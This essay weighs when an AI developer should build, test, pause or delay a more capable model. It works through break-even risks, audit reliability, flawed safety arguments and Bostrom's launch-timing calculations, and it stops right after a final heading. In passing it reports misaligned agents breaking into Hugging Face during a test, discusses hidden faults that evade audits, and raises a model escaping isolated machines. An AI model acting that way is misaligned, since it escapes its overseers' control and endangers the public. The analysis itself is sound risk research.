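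Doctors can often also run a test before they decide whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two limits for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower limit, test first between the two, and treat immediately above the upper one. The limits depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's effects. The break-even formula for the fifth model leaves out the option of testing first. If waiting a year could produce evidence that would change the decision, waiting might be better than either building the model now or never building it.

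A risk-averse developer would also set its limit below the break-even risk. If the loss were 10 times the gain, a developer that counted every risk of catastrophe double would treat a 3.4% risk as nearly 7%. That is still below break-even, so it would build the model, but it would have much less room for error in its estimate.

### How good a test must be

Once the developer has a break-even risk, it can work out how strong its evidence needs to be. The assumptions it used to interpret its audits, including a 10% chance of a hidden fault, imply a 5% risk of catastrophe before any audit.

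If the loss is 100 times the gain, the developer needs to reduce that risk to about 1%, which it can do only with audits that a faulty model would have at most a 16% chance of passing. The original audits, which a faulty model had a 60% chance of passing, were far too weak. The person who initially gave a hidden fault a 50% probability would need audits that a faulty model would have less than a 2% chance of passing.

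If the loss is only 10 times the gain, the developer's initial risk estimate of 5% is below the limit, so it could build the model without any audit. The more suspicious person would still want audits that a faulty model had at most a 20% chance of passing. The standard of proof therefore depends on the stakes and on people's initial estimates of the risk, and a reviewer should ask the developer to state both.

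If nobody knows how to make audits that good, the developer might argue that it has done everything possible and should be allowed to proceed. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that using every available safety measure doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable, because that risk must also be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it. A developer whose best audits leave a 3.4% risk has not met a 1% limit. Being able to revise an assessment is also of little use if the first sign of a mistake is an irreversible catastrophe.

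### When people can ignore a danger

People have to decide whether to take a danger seriously before they can decide whether to stop a project because of it. The philosopher Huw Price thinks many commentators on AI go wrong at the first step. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today and described talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He replies that some of the field's leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, take the risk seriously. He accepts that other major figures disagree. But he argues that dismissing a real threat to humanity would do so much harm that people who want to dismiss it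 need to be extremely sure, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise for that.

Price illustrates this asymmetry with a passage from Douglas. An emergency room tries very hard not to send home anyone who is having a heart attack, so it admits many people who turn out to be fine. A criminal court tries very hard not to convict innocent people, so it lets some guilty ones go. In each case, the worse mistake determines which side must provide stronger evidence.

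This is a good argument against dismissing the danger, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer should stop. Investigating a danger is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up everything a new model might do, so by the break-even formula, a much smaller probability of catastrophe can justify investigating. Someone could reasonably want researchers to study a 1 in 100,000 risk from the fifth model and still think the developer should build it.

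*Nature*'s point was also about limited attention. Price answers that the two kinds of risk are connected and that good regulation has to deal with both. That is sensible, but it leaves open how to divide money and researchers between them.

Price also proposes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk to the human species from AI. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. The comparison leaves out benefits. For 1 in 10 million to be the break-even risk, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be about 10 million times the gain from success. Some people who care about future generations would accept that ratio, but it needs a separate argument.

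Aircraft designers use an even lower figure, a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats this as an analogy, not a target for alignment. Aviation has long accident records and well-understood failure modes, while alignment has neither. Navaie concludes that a safety claim should need stronger evidence the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. Reviewers can apply this principle without having to measure a one-in-a-billion risk.

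Price defends these comparisons against the objection that they are meaningless because nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophes. Decision-makers often have to use rough estimates from experts, Price argues, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no large trials to rely on either. Estimates of the space shuttle's risk differed enormously. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch.

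### When the safety argument is wrong

A very low estimate of risk, like the NASA managers' figure, depends on an argument that may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this can make. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

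P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first part covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The second part is then 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

Serious scientific mistakes are common enough to matter. One statistical analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make mistakes too, even when they know lives are at stake. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, mostly because their model had neglected a reaction involving one form of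 lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

Particle colliders provide the main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis, whose argument had about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

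The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The mistake hadn't hidden a real danger, but nobody could have known that before correcting it.

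Similar fears about black holes arose over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and notes that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the existing safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

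An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose the invented developer does more research and claims that the fifth model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.5%.

That is about 50 times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer had claimed a risk of one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 0.5%. This is low enough if the loss is 100 times the gain, but not if it is 1,000 times.

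A 5% chance of a mistake is not an especially harsh assumption. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine how confident people can be in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. They took a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, although a case that supports the same claim with several different arguments might do better.

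The reviewer also has to justify the 10%. A flawed argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, so if the argument fails completely, the natural estimate is whatever the risk would have been without it. In the running example, the developer put that risk at 5% and the more suspicious person put it at 25%, so the reviewer's 10% is between the two. If the reviewer instead had good reason to think the risk would be only 0.1% without the argument, the overall risk would be about 0.015%.

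Adding a second argument can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster is 10% only if both arguments fail. If the failures are independent, both arguments fail 0.25% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.035%. The best safety analysis for the Geneva collider combined three arguments in this way. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous one would have to. The third was that, even if both claims were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

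The second argument helps much less if it is likely to fail along with the first. If it fails in half the cases where the first does, the overall risk is still about 0.26%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. If they all assume that Anthropic's persona selection model is correct, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI systems do more of the research, because copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes.

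Independent checking is the obvious remedy, but alignment researchers may do little of it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and with such a small sample the true share could be as high as about 28%.

Allowing for error also lowers predictions of almost certain disaster. Suppose someone argues that the risk is 95%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then 78%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt reduces very high estimates just as it increases very low ones. A reviewer who adjusts the developer's figures for possible error therefore has to adjust MIRI's too.

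### Whether the same reasoning forbids everything

No argument for safety is infallible, so someone could use this reasoning against any activity. The night before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April. AI developers can similarly ask critics when anyone could ever proceed if a possible mistake in the safety argument is enough to stop a project.

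Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. The two possibilities cancel out, so people can ignore both. For AI, critics have described a specific way in which building a powerful misaligned system could lead to disaster. A developer can answer that not building it would also be dangerous, but must then explain how and estimate that risk too.

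The reasoning also matters only when the stakes are very high. Ord and colleagues observe that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same additional chance of a house fire doesn't. If the fourth model makes a mistake in a spreadsheet, the owner can correct it, so the developer doesn't need a second independent argument before letting the model edit spreadsheets.

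Even when the stakes are very high, evidence of safety can be sufficient. Independent arguments can't eliminate the possibility of error, but they can reduce it until the remaining risk is below the break-even level. A critic who says that no evidence could be sufficient must therefore believe either that a catastrophe would be almost infinitely worse than success would be good, or that nobody can produce arguments that fail independently.

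Price accepts that his principle could seem to prohibit almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. He replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for the fifth model, whose estimated risk is 3.4% or 20%. It would not be enough for a critic who put the risk at one in a trillion and relied on the size of the disaster to justify stopping.

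## Weighing what delay costs against what it buys

The break-even formula compares building the fifth model with never building it, but a worried developer is more likely to wait a year and then decide again. Waiting can seem harmless because the people an earlier model would have saved can rarely be identified. Amodei (2026) gives an exception in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

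### The case against waiting

The *opportunity cost* of waiting is the good that people miss in the meantime. Bostrom thinks it could be enormous, because 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that people who warn about superintelligence sometimes make, which makes refusing look safe. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease might live for several months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation is much more likely to kill the patient today, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skillful surgeon, but might die before then.

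His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

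(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be about 33%.

This is the break-even formula measured in years of life. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so a catastrophe is only about 3% as bad as success is good. The invented developer considered losses of 10 and 100 times the gain, which gave limits of about 9% and 1%. Bostrom's limit is much higher only because he values the outcomes differently.

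The calculation assumes that everyone gets the longer life. One commenter on the paper doubted this and suggested that only billionaires might get it. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else stayed at 40 years, the average would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 25%.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom next allows for the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If people launch after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

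(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first part is the time before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is largest if people launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and this threshold is about 19%. If it halves the risk every year, r is about 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4%.

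A threshold of 19% follows from the assumptions, though it sounds reckless. If the risk is 20%, a year of safety work would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people would die, each of whom would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting would also lower the overall chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months.

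The table gives some of Bostrom's results. Where a 3% yearly discount rate changes the answer, the discounted result is in brackets.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now (never) | Launch now (never) |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
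| 10% | Launch now | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is short when safety work progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low. It is often short when progress is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when progress is between these extremes or when the starting risk is extremely high. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but a commenter who rebuilt the calculation found that the correct figure is about 31.4 years.

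Discounting, which gives less weight to years of life the further away they are, usually lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit of success is centuries away while the danger of dying in the launch is immediate. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, which makes a gamble on a very long life less attractive and lengthens the wait somewhat.

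The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will and has more to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favor an earlier date.

People who repeated the calculation every year would eventually launch, because the threshold stays where it is while the risk falls toward it. One commenter had worried that they would get the same advice to wait each time and never launch.

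### Why he prefers a pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and only 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years and reduces the risk to about 10%. If it starts at 5%, the best pause is under four months.

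Extra time is therefore most useful when the system is ready but not yet in full use. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it even makes sense to speed up earlier development to reach this period sooner. For the invented developer, this would mean training the fifth model now and pausing before its release.

That plan works only if the developer can train and study the model without losing control of it. Bostrom's calculations place all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. If the last reversible step comes before training or early in testing, a pause at the end comes too late. The developer would need to make sure its isolated machines really were isolated before counting on the fast safety progress Bostrom expects.

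### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. But in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction, provided that people who don't exist yet also count. The two papers are consistent because they count different people. A delay of a century would deprive nearly everyone alive today of their chance at a much longer life, but it is a tiny part of a future that could last for millions of years.

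A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, can be used to calculate how long to delay launch if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Under that aim, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of a successful launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If, for illustration, that chance is 0.1%, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the calculation for people alive today gave a best wait of eight months.

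Someone doesn't have to go that far to favor a much longer wait. The commenter who found the mistake in the table also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the same case, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. None of the cases in Bostrom's table would then call for an immediate launch. This is probably the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use his figures in a real decision, because most people care at least a little about what happens after they die.

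Replying to several critics in the comments, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but that it might be one part of a more complex view and is worth working out separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. One critic accepted that governments care less about future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

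Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Existing people want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that a patient can use a risk analysis and still make the final decision, and that who should decide about AI is a separate question. That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

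The mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaint is about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he finds excessive, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

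Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A commenter noticed that the simplest calculation would then favor killing 97% of people at random if the other 3% got slightly more than 1,400 years each. Most people would find this monstrous, but to anyone who cares about the future at all, it is better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from allowing technology to continue. Given that reply, a developer can't use the 97% figure to decide what to do, and Bostrom does write in the paper that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

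Several commenters also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. A developer who cites the 170,000 daily deaths should therefore say how many of those deaths existing models or ordinary medical research could prevent without the fifth model.

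### Growth against extinction

Economists have weighed the risk of extinction against gains in income as well as gains in years of life. In the simplest model in this literature, from Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Each further year makes people richer, but as they get richer, extra income adds less to their well-being and they have better lives to lose. The planner will therefore usually want to stop at some point.

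If growth is g a year and the risk of extinction is δ a year, the planner should stop when a year of life becomes worth g/δ times a year's consumption. For example, if AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the threshold is 10. If a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, the planner should not stop yet.

The answer then depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, and a small difference in that rate changes the answer greatly even when the assumptions about AI stay the same. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would be about 55 times richer, but humanity would have a 33% chance of going extinct. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

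The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, and years of life are also what people risk losing. So a developer who expects the fifth model mainly to make people richer can justify much less risk than one who expects it to help people live much longer.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses that make AI safer. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the table of pauses. The code sometimes returned an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Once corrected, it showed that pausing was worthwhile under some assumptions. Any developer relying on such a model should let somebody else rerun it.

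### What the invented developer could learn by waiting

A developer that waits can change course after learning something new, a possibility missing from both Bostrom's simplest calculation and the choice Jones's planner faces. This benefit is the *option value* that Sunstein saw in leaving a forest standing. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than a comparison of today's average outcomes would suggest.

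Consider again the 870 hypothetical developers who saw good audits, of whom 60 would have a hidden fault in their fifth model. Let the gain from success be 1 and the loss from a catastrophe be 10, and suppose as before that a hidden fault leads to catastrophe half the time. If all 870 build now, 840 will succeed and 30 will cause a catastrophe. The average value of building now is

(840 × 1 − 30 × 10)/870 ≈ 0.62.

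Now suppose that a year of research would produce a test that catches 80% of hidden faults and never raises a false alarm. The test would catch 48 of the 60, and those developers would stop. The other 822 would build, including 12 with a fault that the test had missed, and 6 of those would cause a catastrophe. Before any cost of delay, the average value of waiting is

(816 × 1 − 6 × 10)/870 ≈ 0.87.

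Waiting is therefore better if the delay would lose less than about 25% of the good that the fifth model would do. If the model would do equal good in each of 20 years and the delay removed one of them, the loss would be 5%, and the developer should clearly wait. Even without false alarms, 24 of the developers who stop do so because of a fault that would never have caused a catastrophe, but avoiding 24 catastrophes is worth far more than those 24 lost successes.

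Information has option value only if some possible result would change the decision. The table, also an illustration, shows what the developer should do for different sizes of loss.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Without the test | If it finds a fault | If it finds nothing | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 times the gain | Build | Build | Build | 0 |
| 10 times the gain | Build | Stop | Build | 0.25 |
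| 100 times the gain | Don't build | Stop | Build | 0.25 |
| 1,000 times the gain | Don't build | Stop | Don't build | 0 |

The first row uses the ratio from Bostrom's simplest calculation. A model with a known fault has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is still below his 97% limit, so the developer would build it anyway and the test would be useless. This assumes the developer can't repair a fault after finding it. If the developer could, the test would be valuable even with Bostrom's figures.

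In the last row, even a model that passes the test has a 0.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is above the 0.1% limit. A critic who would oppose the fifth model whatever the result can't honestly ask for a year's delay to run the test, and neither can a developer who has already decided to build the model.

The third row is useful for people who want to go ahead. Without the test, the developer shouldn't build the model, but a good result would justify building it. Research that critics demand can therefore be the developer's quickest way to justify going ahead.

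An 80% detection rate is a demanding assumption. In the tests Bostrom models, a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. He notes that such tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, though they can identify clearly terrible systems. The tests still help in his calculations, because people can launch sooner after a series of passes and keep working after failures.

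### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Researchers can't learn some things by waiting, because they need a more capable model to study. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyzes this problem for dangerous technologies in general. People learn partly by developing the technology, which is risky if they can't undo it, and partly by letting time pass, which is a drawback if they are impatient. Going slowly now lets them stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper favors a speed limit that regulators adjust as people learn more.

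*Technology Speed Limits* also gives a cautionary example, the 2023 open letter in which many prominent people called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The signatories argued that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The paper considers the call premature in hindsight, because later models did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. But the paper came out in June, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, and the absence of significant harm can't show that the risk was small at the time.

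*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a business considering AI, which are to adopt it fully, wait, or run a limited pilot. Waiting and piloting both leave the business free to walk away, but with a pilot it also learns about using AI in its own work. According to the paper, a delay or a pilot counts as a real option only if a meaningful decision remains to be made and the possible losses are limited.

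The closest the developer could come to a pilot would be to train a version of the fifth model that is only slightly more capable than the fourth, keep it on isolated machines, and run every test it has. This could reveal faults that no amount of work on the fourth model would uncover. But if the pilot model could escape, the possible losses wouldn't be limited, and the developer would already have made the irreversible choice. The developer should also decide in advance what would make it stop, because it will be reluctant to throw the model away after spending heavily on training.

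### What the extra time is for

These calculations assume that somebody uses the time well. If a year's research has only a 20% chance of producing the test, the expected benefit of waiting falls from 0.25 to 0.05, which only just offsets the loss of one year in 20. If nobody works on the test, the developer loses the full year and then makes the same decision with the same evidence.

Amodei used to oppose slowing down largely because he saw no good use for the extra time. In 2023, models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models offer almost endless material for research, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

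He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thinks a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet. He still opposes a halt, but he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

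His question is worth asking any developer that proposes a delay. The invented developer should be able to name the research it would do during the year, who would do it, and which results would lead it to build or abandon the fifth model. If it plans to spend the year improving the model's abilities and leave the safety work until the end, it will lose much of the delay's intended benefit.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes between the danger from existing AI systems and the danger of moving to more capable ones. A pause stops only the second. An extra month is worthwhile if the research done in it reduces the danger still ahead by more than the danger people face from existing AI during that month. If criminals are using an existing model to attack hospitals, and the next one would help defend the hospitals, waiting does more harm than it first appears.

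The simplest version of this comparison assumes that after a pause the developer follows exactly the path it would have taken without one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that this is unrealistic because computing power keeps growing, so a developer that waits has more of it when it resumes. Bostrom also worries that AI could advance explosively after a pause if hardware and algorithms keep improving during it. The fifth model might then differ from the fourth much more than the developer had planned, which would make the old audits an even poorer guide. A gradual restart, or a pause that also limited the growth of computing power, would reduce this problem.

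### Rivals who don't wait

The developer's competitors may continue while it waits. If one of them would have built a similar model anyway, the risk from that model exists whether or not the developer waits, so it is no reason to hurry. The risk from competitors counts against waiting only to the extent that the delay makes a reckless launch more likely. People who argue "if we don't, somebody worse will" often overlook this distinction.

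For example, suppose a rival's model would have a 20% risk of catastrophe. With a loss of 10 times the gain, launching it has an expected value of −1.2. If there is a chance q that the developer's delay leads to this launch when it otherwise wouldn't have happened, the value of waiting falls from 0.87 to

0.87 × (1 − q) − 1.2 × q.

This equals the 0.62 from building now when q is about 12%. Above that, waiting is worse even if the delay does no other harm. If the rival were as careful as the developer, waiting would still be better, because at worst it would lead to the same launch the developer was considering. The argument from rivals therefore depends on both how likely they are to get ahead and how much more dangerous they are than the developer.

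The case for a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer pausing for as long as its lead lasts, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that nobody clearly leads at present and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but development might move to other countries or into secret military programs. An international ban could prevent more of this, but it would also be more likely to become permanent, and enforcing it could require a dangerous concentration of power. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more.

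He doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is. Some depend on the design of the pause. A fixed end date, for instance, makes a permanent ban less likely, and inspections make secret programs harder to run.

### A year or two, or many years

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei's slowdown is far too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the extra time probably requires an international agreement. Amodei also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but as a later and more difficult step.

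How long a delay people think is needed depends on how fast they expect safety research to progress. Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would take about 28 years if research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, and a little over four if it removed half. Doing it in two years would require removing about 78% each year. Companies hope that AI will speed up safety research enough to make progress this fast. Lifland calls their plans for this nebulous and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

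Delays can also be much less effective than they sound. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can be used to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that if this began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimated delays are midpoints of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a reviewer should ask how much later the dangerous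 capability would arrive, because the length of the pause may be a poor guide to that.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland's plan allows for that danger. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind, while looking for ways to slow China down.

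## Checking whether the argument depends on tiny probabilities

Human extinction would be so great a loss that multiplying it by almost any probability gives a large expected loss. Some people therefore suspect that the case for slowing down would sound just as strong if the danger were extremely unlikely. A *Pascalian argument* is one whose conclusion depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Most people distrust such arguments, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with them.

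### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence. A believer gives up only finite goods, such as some pleasures, and gains eternal happiness if God exists. Pascal treated that happiness as infinitely valuable. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite value is infinite, so the bet is worth making however unlikely God's existence is. A common objection is that a different god might reward only unbelievers. Unbelief would then also have infinite expected value, and the calculation would no longer favor belief.

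The problem doesn't require infinite values. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains that Yudkowsky first described a finite version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal still refuses, because he finds that promise much harder to believe than a promise of 100 livres.

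The mugger then says he has magic powers and can grant any finite number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and would keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his 10 livres as much as one happy day, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore exactly balance the cost. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain

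1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days,

or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal hands it over.

The mugger wins because he can choose the prize after hearing Pascal's probability. Pascal could repeat his earlier reply that bigger promises are less believable, but that protects him only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promises grow. It isn't obvious why the probability should fall that fast, since someone who really had such powers might grant a quadrillion days as easily as a million.

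### What it costs to refuse the mugger

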